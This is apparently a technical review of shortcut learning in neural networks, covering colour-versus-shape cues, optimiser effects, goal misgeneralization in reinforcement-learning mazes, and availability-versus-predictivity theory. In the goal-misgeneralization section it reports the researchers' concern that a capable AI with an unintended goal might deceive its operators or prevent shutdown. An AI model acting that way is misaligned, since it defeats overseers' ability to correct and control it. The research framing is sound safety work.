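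The effect of network size on random solutions is just as unsettled. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved results for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. Their results disagree with both sets of experiments.

| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | little change | worse |
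| Pakman and colleagues | better | mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | worse | better |

These studies measured accuracy on new data without adding competing cues, so they give only indirect evidence about colour and shape. A more informative test would sample random weights to find networks that fit a small diagonal set, in which colour and shape both predict the label, and count how many of those networks follow colour. With three classes, each additional image would make a fit roughly three times rarer, so the set would have to be very small.

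### Changing the training algorithm

The set of weight settings that fit the data doesn't depend on the training algorithm. If the number of these settings that encode each cue were all that decided which cue wins, the same cue should win when the same network is trained with a different algorithm. Scimeca and colleagues trained their fully connected network and ResNet20 with Adam and their vision transformer with SGD, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the architecture.

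Muon, a newer algorithm than SGD, updates weights differently, which should affect which cues a network learns. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, which we can write as $G = USV^\top$, where $S$ contains the strength of each direction of change. SGD moves furthest along the strongest directions. Muon uses approximately $UV^\top$ as its update instead, so it moves about equally far along every direction.

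*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) compares Muon with gradient descent in a linear model. In one example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. By the paper's formulas, after 62 steps an idealised Muon has completely learned the component for the rarest class and about three quarters of the component for the most common. Gradient descent with the same step size has learned 18% of the rarest class's component and 32% of the most common's. Both eventually reach the same solution, so in this model the choice of algorithm matters only if training stops early.

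They then trained a four-layer network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a red or green background that matched the label in 99% of training images. The strongest components of the pixel data corresponded to colour, and the digit's shape appeared in weaker ones. All the algorithms were almost perfect on aligned images. On conflicting images, Muon did better than two related algorithms that normalise the gradient differently, especially early in training, but Shampoo, another algorithm that works on whole matrices, had no clear advantage over Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings by its accuracy averaged over aligned and conflicting images, which requires knowing the shortcut.

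Muon also beat SGD on digits stacked above photographs, where the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. Retraining only the last layer gave much better results for Muon than for SGD, so the networks trained with Muon represented more of the photograph. Adam eventually performed about as well as Muon.

Muon doesn't always reduce reliance on the shortcut, though. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit. The pixel's location depended on the class, so the pixel and the digit each predicted the label perfectly. They then gave test digits the pixel of a different class. The same convolutional network, trained on the same data, relied more on the digit when trained with SGD and more on the pixel when trained with Muon.

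The number of solutions of each kind was the same for both algorithms, so it can't explain why the preferred cue changed, though it may still determine which cues networks have a realistic chance of learning. The whole difference can't be attributed to Muon's equal steps either, because the two algorithms also had different learning rates, and the Muon runs included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

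SGD's preference is also hard to reconcile with the complexity explanation. The pixel rule can be described very briefly, as a list of ten locations, while a rule for recognising handwritten digits needs a far longer description. Yet SGD favoured the digit. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD at recognising digits without the pixel. Brightness changes how strongly the pixel shows up in the input, but not the length of the pixel rule.

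## 2022–2023: Colour and shape as goals in a maze

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. An agent that relies on a shortcut may end up in the wrong place, whereas a classifier that does so gives a wrong label. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a choice between colour and shape in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2022.

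Researchers trained an agent to find its way through randomly generated mazes to a yellow diagonal line, using only an image of the maze. The line's colour and shape never changed, but its location varied from maze to maze, so location was useless as a cue. For the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, not counting those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

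As in a diagonal training set, both cues were perfectly reliable in training. But the task required less than classification because there was only one kind of goal. A classifier has to tell red squares from green ellipses, whereas this agent only had to tell the line from the maze around it. Colour is enough for that, and it is easy to detect. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network can recognise a colour category from a single pixel.

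### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. An agent that gets stuck in an unfamiliar maze has lost its skills, which is a different failure.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the environment:

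$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first probability averages the probability of the path over possible goals $R$, assuming that the agent pursues one of them. The second averages it over fixed rules of behaviour $d$ that need not serve any goal. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If the agent earns little reward in the new environment, but the first probability is higher on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues computed both probabilities only in a small grid world, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For the mazes, they judged the goal from the agent's behaviour.

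Going to the gem was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, because the reward in training was the same for "reach yellow things" and "reach lines". Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only in that case. The intended goal is clearer in their experiment with the platform game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, much as a few exceptions had helped the classifiers in DiagViB-6.

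Goal misgeneralization matters for AI safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can steer towards bad outcomes, which can be more harmful than the accidents an incompetent agent may cause. Langosco and colleagues worry that a highly capable system with an unintended goal might deceive its operators or stop them from shutting it down. Specifying the reward correctly doesn't rule out an unintended goal, as Google DeepMind (2022) also emphasises, because an agent can earn the same reward in training while pursuing a different goal. Later work therefore examines the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In its theoretical model, approximately maximising average reward can produce goal misgeneralization, while minimising the worst-case expected regret can't. In grid worlds, existing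 regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but they didn't always succeed.

### Objects too small to see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the original mazes and found that the choice between gem and line was uneven. The software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in a 25 by 25 maze is two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

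These differences matter, but the disappearing objects probably can't explain the whole result. Suppose an agent had no preference, went to the visible object when only one was visible, and was equally likely to reach either one first otherwise. It would reach the gem first in about $0.5 + (0.8-0.5)/2 = 65\%$ of trials, well below 89%.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version. Every maze was five squares by five and had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Each of an object's three colour channels was either 0 or 255, the minimum or maximum. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. Agents in the same group differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the training mazes. For each pair of objects, every agent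 faced the same 1,000 new levels.

Even an agent that always heads for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek paired a yellow line with an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore treat a score of 80% as a full preference for one object, 50% as no preference, and 20% as a full preference for the other. The 89% in the original experiment isn't directly comparable with these scores, because Langosco and colleagues excluded some of the crossings.

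Skill was measured by the average number of steps to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

### Replacing the red line with a green one

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem and kept their skills, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference.

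Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave the same agents a green line instead of the red one. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The change should have made little difference if the agents treated red and green alike as wrong colours. Many agents that seemed to have learned colour when tested with the red line therefore seemed to have learned shape when tested with the green one.

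The images' red, green and blue channels explain this. Yellow is full red plus full green, so on a black background an agent can find a yellow line in either of those two channels. The table shows which channels each object is visible in.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
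| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel can appear to prefer colour in one test and shape in another. When it chooses between a red line and a yellow gem, it can detect only the gem, so its behaviour looks like a preference for colour. When the line is green, both objects are equally bright in that channel, and the line looks exactly like the training goal. If the same agent goes to the line, its behaviour looks like a preference for shape.

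An agent that uses only the red channel should do the reverse, choosing the gem over the green line and often the red line over the gem. But in the textured mazes, few agents favoured the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures caused this, because they contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which makes objects easier to detect in some channels than in others. When they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

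### What the channels leave unexplained

If this account is right, a direct choice between a red and a green line should show which channel an agent uses. The 100 agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that these agents used both channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then found that the agents that preferred green to red lines were generally the ones that also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. In a linear regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$).

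The other 44% is too large to come from chance in the test levels, since with 1,000 levels the standard error of an agent's score is at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of it could arise because scores level off near 20% and 80%, so the relationship isn't a straight line. But some agents clearly don't fit the account. One preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel couldn't have detected the red line, so this one may have learned the line's shape as well as a weaker preference for green.

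The green channel alone also can't fully explain why an agent would choose a green line over a yellow gem. Both objects contain green, so an agent that used only that channel and ignored shape would choose each about half the time. A strong preference for the line means the agent also responds to shape or to the red in the gem. The channel determines which objects the agent can detect, but shape may still influence its choice between them.

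The behaviour of a group of 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background is harder to explain. Red occupies a single channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no ambiguity. Offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents should have gone to the line, which looks the same as the training goal in the red channel. Instead they split roughly evenly, which the paper leaves unexplained. In another test, these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time. That rate is higher than even a full preference for red would produce, so they seem to have avoided the other line, perhaps because it resembled a wall to them. A yellow line contains green, so the same avoidance could have sent some of them to the red gem.

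### Rare agents

The largest group consisted of 512 agents trained to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three channels, so the agents had more ways to detect the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

Only one of the 512 agents was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two others had no preference between a white line and a yellow line, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

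Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe such outliers as occurring in roughly 1 in 500 agents, but a single case among 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. They also looked at 22 numbers per agent without deciding beforehand what would count as unusual, so some agent was likely to stand out. Still, this agent's preference for the white gem was measured over 1,000 levels, so it is a stable property of the agent and not a fluke of the test, even though the agent's training differed from the others' only in the random seed.

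### A later maze in which shape mattered more

The closest later experiment found the opposite, that shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a black, red or blue object in the shape of a cross, plus, ring or diamond, then offered them pairs of objects, including new combinations.

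However, the result depended on the particular colours and shapes. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Brown and Young also fitted a model to the choices of 298 agents, some of which were trained with a second goal or a distracting object. The model gives each feature a strength, which reflects how much training on that feature affects later choices.

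| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Blue and red rank above the diamond, so results from diamonds alone might have suggested that colour matters more than shape. Black was also the colour of the walls, so it was a poor cue for finding the goal and lowered the average for colour.

Colour channels may have contributed here too. The floor must have been lighter than black, since agents learned to reach black objects. If it was white, then red, blue and black objects all looked equally dark in the green channel and differed only in shape. An agent that relied on that channel would appear to prefer shape, even if its network had no general tendency to do so. Brown and Young attribute the preference to convolutional networks, but they used only one architecture, which differed from the one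 in the earlier mazes.

The same problem can affect any test that names its factors in human terms. "Red line against yellow gem" sounds like a choice between shape and colour, but the network may detect only one of the two objects. A safer test would use several colours, including some that share channels with the training colour, and check that every object is visible in each channel the network might use.

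### How many training runs are enough

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed and relied on the large number of related agents to average out chance differences. This works better for estimating the overall effect of shape than for comparing two agents, such as those trained on the red cross and the red diamond.

A few training runs can easily miss a different outcome. If a fifth of seeds led to a different preference, five runs would still all agree about a third of the time. An outcome as rare as 1 in 500 would not appear in 100 runs 82% of the time. The colour preference in dSprites is well supported, since all 100 ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks shared it, so an exception rate above about 3% is unlikely.

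A different random seed often changes the strength of a network's preference without reversing it. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet and tested whether each matched an object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. The copies chose shape 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, or two to three of the 50 test cases. Their ordinary accuracy was almost identical.

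In other tasks, the seed can help determine which rule a network follows. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to recognise valid strings of brackets. A network could fit the training data either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string, but they disagreed about strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The number of layers, the weight decay and the seed all affected which rule they followed. The point at which training stops can matter too. In the language experiments of *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), networks trained with some seeds kept switching between rules during training, while their accuracy on familiar data stayed steady.

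Larger models may vary less. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found that training was highly consistent, apart from a few outlier runs. But it compared the models' general performance and linguistic representations, which may not show whether they learned the same rules. The bracket networks also looked alike until Li and colleagues tested them on strings for which the two rules gave different answers.

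## 2023–2026: Predictive cues against easily extracted ones

In Brown and Young's mazes, whether networks relied on colour or shape depended on the particular colours and shapes used. Most earlier experiments also compared a few fixed cues. They could show which cue a network relied on, but not how much easier to extract a cue must be before the network relies on it over a more predictive one.

Hermann and colleagues separated a cue's predictivity from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. An earlier theory, gradient starvation, gives each cue a single "strength" that rises with both. From that number alone, one can't tell whether a network is sensibly using a good predictor or neglecting a better one because it is harder to extract.

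### Two cues with adjustable scale

Each example starts with a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and two numbers, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core cue $z_c$:

$$z_s = y\,\mu_s + \varepsilon_s, \qquad z_c = y\,\mu_c + \varepsilon_c$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_c$ are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6 in the main experiments. The best guess of the label from one cue alone is the cue's sign, so the distance $\mu$ determines the predictivity. A $\mu$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a $\mu$ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

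The network never sees these two numbers. It receives a list of 100 values,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha$, which Hermann and colleagues call amplification, stands for anything that makes a cue larger in the input, such as greater contrast or repetition in many places. It has no effect on predictivity, because multiplying a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign.

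The other way to alter availability is nesting, in which the generator passes a cue through a random network with a chosen number of layers before adding it to the input. The information is still there, but the trained network has to undo more layers to recover it.

### Reliance beyond the optimum

After training on 3,200 examples, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and measured its reliance on the shortcut:

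$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\Big(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\Big)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the network's answer, written as 0 or 1. A network that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the core cue scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is this score minus the score of the statistically optimal classifier.

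The optimal classifier changes a lot with the shortcut's predictivity. The table gives values calculated from the generator, with the core cue at 0.90.

| Shortcut's predictivity | Optimal weight on shortcut, relative to core cue | Accuracy of optimal classifier | Optimal reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 92.4% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.41 | 90.7% | −0.67 |
| 0.78 | about 0 | 90.0% | about −1 |

Below 0.78, the optimal weight on the shortcut is negative. The two cues share much of their noise, so a weak shortcut is more useful for correcting the core cue's errors than for predicting the label directly.

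A network can therefore have a positive bias without preferring the shortcut outright. One example network from Hermann and colleagues had a bias of 0.53. If the cues were equally predictive, that network would clearly favour the shortcut. If the shortcut's predictivity were 0.85, the same bias would give a reliance of about −0.14, so the network would still use the core cue slightly more.

### What scale, depth and nonlinearity did

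When both cues had a predictivity of 0.90, eight-layer networks preferred the one with the larger scale. If the shortcut's scale was large enough, they preferred it even when it was the worse predictor. The results were similar when the noise correlation was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6.

How much this bias reduces accuracy depends on the setting. At equal predictivity, a network that uses only the shortcut gets 90% right and the optimal classifier gets 92.4%, so correcting the imbalance in ordinary training would improve accuracy only slightly. At a predictivity of 0.85, using only the shortcut lowers accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points.

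To test the effect of architecture, Hermann and colleagues fixed the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85 and made its scale 64 times that of the core cue. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. In another test, the two cues were equally predictive and the scale ratio was 32. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations were more biased than linear networks, which were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

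A linear model should be unbiased if it trains for long enough. If a cue becomes ten times larger, the model can make the cue's weight ten times smaller and give the same outputs, so the best fit doesn't depend on scale. But scale still matters before training is complete, because gradient descent learns large inputs faster.

Nesting also biased the networks, which preferred the less nested cue when both cues had the same scale. The optimal classifier in this test worked directly from $z_s$ and $z_c$, so it had no nesting to undo. Some of the measured bias could therefore come from networks failing to recover the core cue, rather than recovering it and preferring the other.

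### A circle and a square

Hermann and colleagues then turned the two numbers into pictures. Each image contains a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. The circle's colour encodes the shortcut and the square's colour encodes the core cue. Both cues are colours, so the network's preference for one can't come from colour being easier than shape. The experimenters varied availability by changing an object's pixel footprint, the number of pixels it covers.

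In each image of 224 by 224 pixels, the square covered 400 pixels and the circle covered between 400 and 2,000, or at most 4% of the image. When both colours had a predictivity of 0.90, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle's colour grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even if it was the worse predictor.

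This could happen because a ResNet averages its final features over the whole image. A network that only averaged colour would give the larger circle four times the weight of the square. When the two colours are equally predictive, such a network would be about 91.5% accurate, less than a percentage point below the optimum, so learning to tell the objects apart would barely improve its accuracy. Hermann and colleagues suggest that pixel footprint may also help explain why classifiers use the backgrounds of photographs, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

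### A theory based on very wide networks

The neural tangent kernel offers a way to calculate what a network will learn. For a network $f$ with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

which measures how much a training step on the example $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In an extremely wide network this kernel hardly changes during training, so one can analyse it once, at the start. The network's output then splits into fixed patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. With a squared-error penalty, the error along each pattern shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time. Patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore learned first.

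Hermann and colleagues applied this to their two cues in a network with one hidden layer. They made two approximations to get an exact formula. They let the spread of the examples around each class centre shrink towards zero, and replaced the kernel's dependence on the angle between two inputs with a quadratic, $\tfrac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$, where $u$ is the cosine of the angle.

They then asked how much the learned function changes when one slightly rescales each cue. For a linear network, rescaling either cue makes no difference. For a ReLU network, the direction of the bias is the sign of

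$$(a_s^2\mu_s^2 - a_c^2\mu_c^2)\,(a_s - a_c)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_c$ are the scales of the cues. A positive sign means a bias towards the more available cue. If both cues are equally predictive, the sign is positive whenever the scales differ.

Suppose the core cue has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, so that $\mu_c = 1.2816$ and $\mu_s = 1.0364$. If the shortcut has the larger scale, the formula gives a bias towards it when $a_s\mu_s$ exceeds $a_c\mu_c$, that is, when

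$$\frac{a_s}{a_c} > \frac{1.2816}{1.0364} \approx 1.24$$

At a ratio of 1.2, the shortcut's product is 1.24 and the core cue's is 1.28, so the core cue, which is the better predictor, wins. At a ratio of 1.3, the shortcut's product rises to 1.35 and the shortcut wins. By this formula, a quarter more scale is enough to make up for being 5 points less predictive.

The figure of 1.24 illustrates the effect and is not a forecast for real networks. The predictivities come from bell curves with variance 1, but the formula assumes almost no spread. With so little spread, either cue alone would classify nearly every example correctly. Hermann and colleagues checked the approximations by fitting both the quadratic and the exact ReLU kernel to 50 sampled examples, and the results followed the same trend. However, that check used a standard deviation of 0.01 and class centres at least 0.1 from the boundary,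 so both cues were still almost perfectly predictive.

The formula also predicts only the direction of the bias. The difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative, so a small change in scale has a minute effect. For two cues with equal products, doubling the scale of one lowers the similarity between the old and new functions from 1 to about 0.9999998. The experiments measured a far larger bias than this calculation can explain.

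The linear network is unbiased only in the sense that the theorem defines. With almost no spread, the linear kernel has a single eigenfunction, so rescaling a cue can stretch the learned function but can't change its shape. But the function is proportional to $a_s^2\mu_s z_s + a_c^2\mu_c z_c$, which gives more weight to a cue with a larger scale. On a typical conflicting example, the network's answer follows whichever cue has the larger product $a\mu$, with the same threshold of 1.24. Linear networks showed little bias in the experiments, probably because the data had realistic spread, which makes the best linear fit independent of scale.

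### Birds on backgrounds and smiling faces

Waterbirds contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues made the bird 99% predictive and varied the predictivity of the background. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 became more accurate on images where bird and background agreed and much less accurate where they conflicted. The optimal classifier changed far less. If the background is right 90% of the time and the two cues err independently, the bird is right with odds of 99 to 1 and the background with odds of only 9 to 1, so the optimal classifier follows the bird whenever they conflict.

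Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in CelebA, where the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive" and the other cue was whether the person was smiling. Since predictivity couldn't explain the networks' behaviour, the researchers concluded that the background and the smile were more available than the core cues.

That conclusion isn't independent of the preference it is meant to explain. The comparison also favours the optimal classifier, which is given the type of bird, while the network had to learn to recognise it from about 1,200 photographs. If a network often misidentifies the type of bird, using the background as well could make its predictions more accurate.

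The stronger evidence comes from changing the photographs before training. Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, removed up to eight of nine background patches, turned the background grey, filtered out its fine detail, or covered it with noise. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. When the background was smaller, less colourful or less clear, networks classified more conflicting images by the bird. The same held when they further trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

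Some of these changes can lower the background's predictivity as well as its availability. Removing most of the background or adding heavy noise to it can leave too little to tell land from water. Turning it grey or making the bird larger causes less of this problem, but grey still removes some information, such as the blue of water.

### When an easy cue uses up the training signal

The theory of gradient starvation explains how an easy cue might prevent a network from learning a harder one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, start from the usual penalty for classification, cross-entropy. If $m$ is the network's output in the direction of the right answer, the penalty is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope has the size

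$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the start of training, when $m$ is near 0, each example's gradient is scaled by 0.5. Once colour alone has raised $m$ to 5, the factor is 0.007, which leaves almost no training signal for learning the digit shape, even though the example still contains it.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with points in two dimensions. When separating the classes required a curved boundary, a network with 500 hidden units used both dimensions. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight boundary was enough, the network used only one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't change this.

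For very wide networks, they define a cue's strength as a singular value of the matrix that contains every example's gradient. Let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to the weaker of two cues, and $s_1$ the strength of the stronger one. If the examples couple the two cues slightly, then

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d s_1^2} < 0$$

so strengthening one cue reduces what the network learns about the other. The proof covers two classes and two cues. Strength in this sense grows if a cue is larger in each image and also if it occurs in more images, which is why Hermann and colleagues object that it mixes availability with predictivity.

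The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, so no example's gradient vanishes. It raised accuracy on Colored MNIST with reversed colours from 23.7% to 68.4%, without using the difference between environments that IRM needs.

The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. On images with the reversed colour but no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as an ordinarily trained network, while one trained with IRM scored 49.6%. But the ordinarily trained network was completely certain of its colour-based answers, whereas the one trained with spectral decoupling was unsure enough for the digit to outweigh colour when both were present.

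Colored MNIST is a poor test of whether gradient starvation causes networks to rely on colour, because colour is the better predictor in the training data and networks should favour it even without starvation. Training accuracy with spectral decoupling was only 70.0%, well below the 85% available from colour alone, so the method had moved the network away from the best fit to the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the method's settings with access to the test environment.

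CelebA is a better test because the task was to identify hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. A variant of the method raised accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, from 40.4% to 83.2%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This variant has four settings to tune, two for each class.

### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, doubt that cross-entropy is the main cause of shortcut learning. In their model, spectral decoupling with a very strong penalty gives the same decision boundary as training with squared error, and networks trained with squared error still learn shortcuts.

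They study a linear network whose training examples form clusters. Most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut holds, and a few belong to conflicting ones. Let cluster $k$ contain a share $\pi_k$ of the data and have its centre at distance $\|\mu_k\|$ from the origin, let the centres lie in perpendicular directions, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance within clusters. The eigenvalue and the final weight for each cluster's direction are then

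$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

A larger cluster has a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns it sooner. It also has a larger weight after training. The table shows the calculation for two clusters with 95% and 5% of the data, both at distance 1.

| Variance within clusters | How much faster the large cluster is learned | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
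|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 times | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 7 times | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.9 times | 0.49 | 0.05 |

When the clusters are tight, the network learns the large one much sooner but eventually gives both similar weights. When the clusters are wide, it learns both at similar speeds but gives the large one ten times the weight. Early learning and lasting influence therefore both favour the large cluster, but for different reasons. Lim and colleagues point out that the difference in final weights disappears if one assumes almost no spread, as Hermann and colleagues did.

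The eigenvalue depends on a cluster's share multiplied by its squared distance, so it combines how often a cue occurs with how large the cue is. This is much like strength in the theory of gradient starvation.

For real networks, Lim and colleagues measure availability as the alignment between a set of labels $g$ and the kernel matrix $K$:

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

The value, computed on 500 training images at various points during training, is high if the labels match the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In a version of MNIST with a white patch in the corner, enlarging the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels raised the availability of the patch label, which agrees with the results for circles and squares.

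Shortcut labels also had higher availability than the true labels in Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, but networks didn't always rely mainly on the shortcut. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, colour matched 95% of training labels and the digit matched all of them. The trained networks reached about 92% accuracy on a test where colour was uninformative, so they mostly followed the digit, although they had relied more on colour early in training.

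The availability measure failed more clearly on a modified version of Waterbirds, in which Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and its final answers were closer to the background labels than to the true labels, even though the background labels had lower availability throughout. The network had first learned to call every bird a land bird, which was right for most of the training images. This majority guess was itself a shortcut, and it was closer to the true labels than to the background labels. When several shortcuts compete, the measure can miss one that the network learns later.

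### Whether availability can be known in advance

Availability explains a preference only if it can be determined independently of that preference. In the generator and in the pictures of circles and squares, the experimenters set the scale before training, so the results could have proved them wrong. The initial conclusion about Waterbirds lacked this independent check.

The kernel measure falls in between. Lim and colleagues can calculate it for any labels, but for the photographs they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained networks' answers. In Waterbirds, they assigned the label "water bird" only to water birds on water. Water birds on land received the other label because the networks had called slightly fewer than half of them (47.2%) "water bird". Labels chosen this way are likely to align with what the network has learned.

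The measure also rises as the shortcut's correlation with the true label increases, so it doesn't separate availability from predictivity. It might help to calculate it on images in which the cues vary independently, the kind Hermann and Lampinen used to measure decodability in untrained networks. Decodability is easy to measure before training, but in DiagViB-6 it didn't predict whether networks would favor position or hue. Obtaining Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts requires training a series of networks on each cue.

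Some definitions of a shortcut do not involve prediction. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut by a trained network's answers to pairs of images that agree on one cue and differ on the other. They prove that, under this definition, any network with imperfect accuracy has a shortcut if a core cue exists. This makes the definition useful for describing errors, but it can't explain why the network relied on one cue rather than the other.

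Their experiments also show why a measurement at the start of training may not be enough. On a two-class Colored MNIST, networks learned colour first but later relied mainly on the digit. Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, perhaps because colour is spread over many pixels and survives noise better than an outline does. Smaller batches reduced this reliance. A fixed-kernel theory can describe how quickly a network learns each pattern, but not how training changes the patterns themselves.

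Availability also depends on the network. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in data where most cats were dark and most dogs light. Without pretraining, the colour label was more available than the true label, and the network relied on it. After pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the true label was more available, and the network mostly relied on that.

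Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, sets in advance how hard each cue is to extract. Each cue is a string of $d$ bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings are harder because there are more possible halves, 252 for 10 bits and 184,756 for 20. This extends Hermann and Lampinen's exclusive-or task to a range of difficulties. Flipping some labels sets a cue's predictivity separately.

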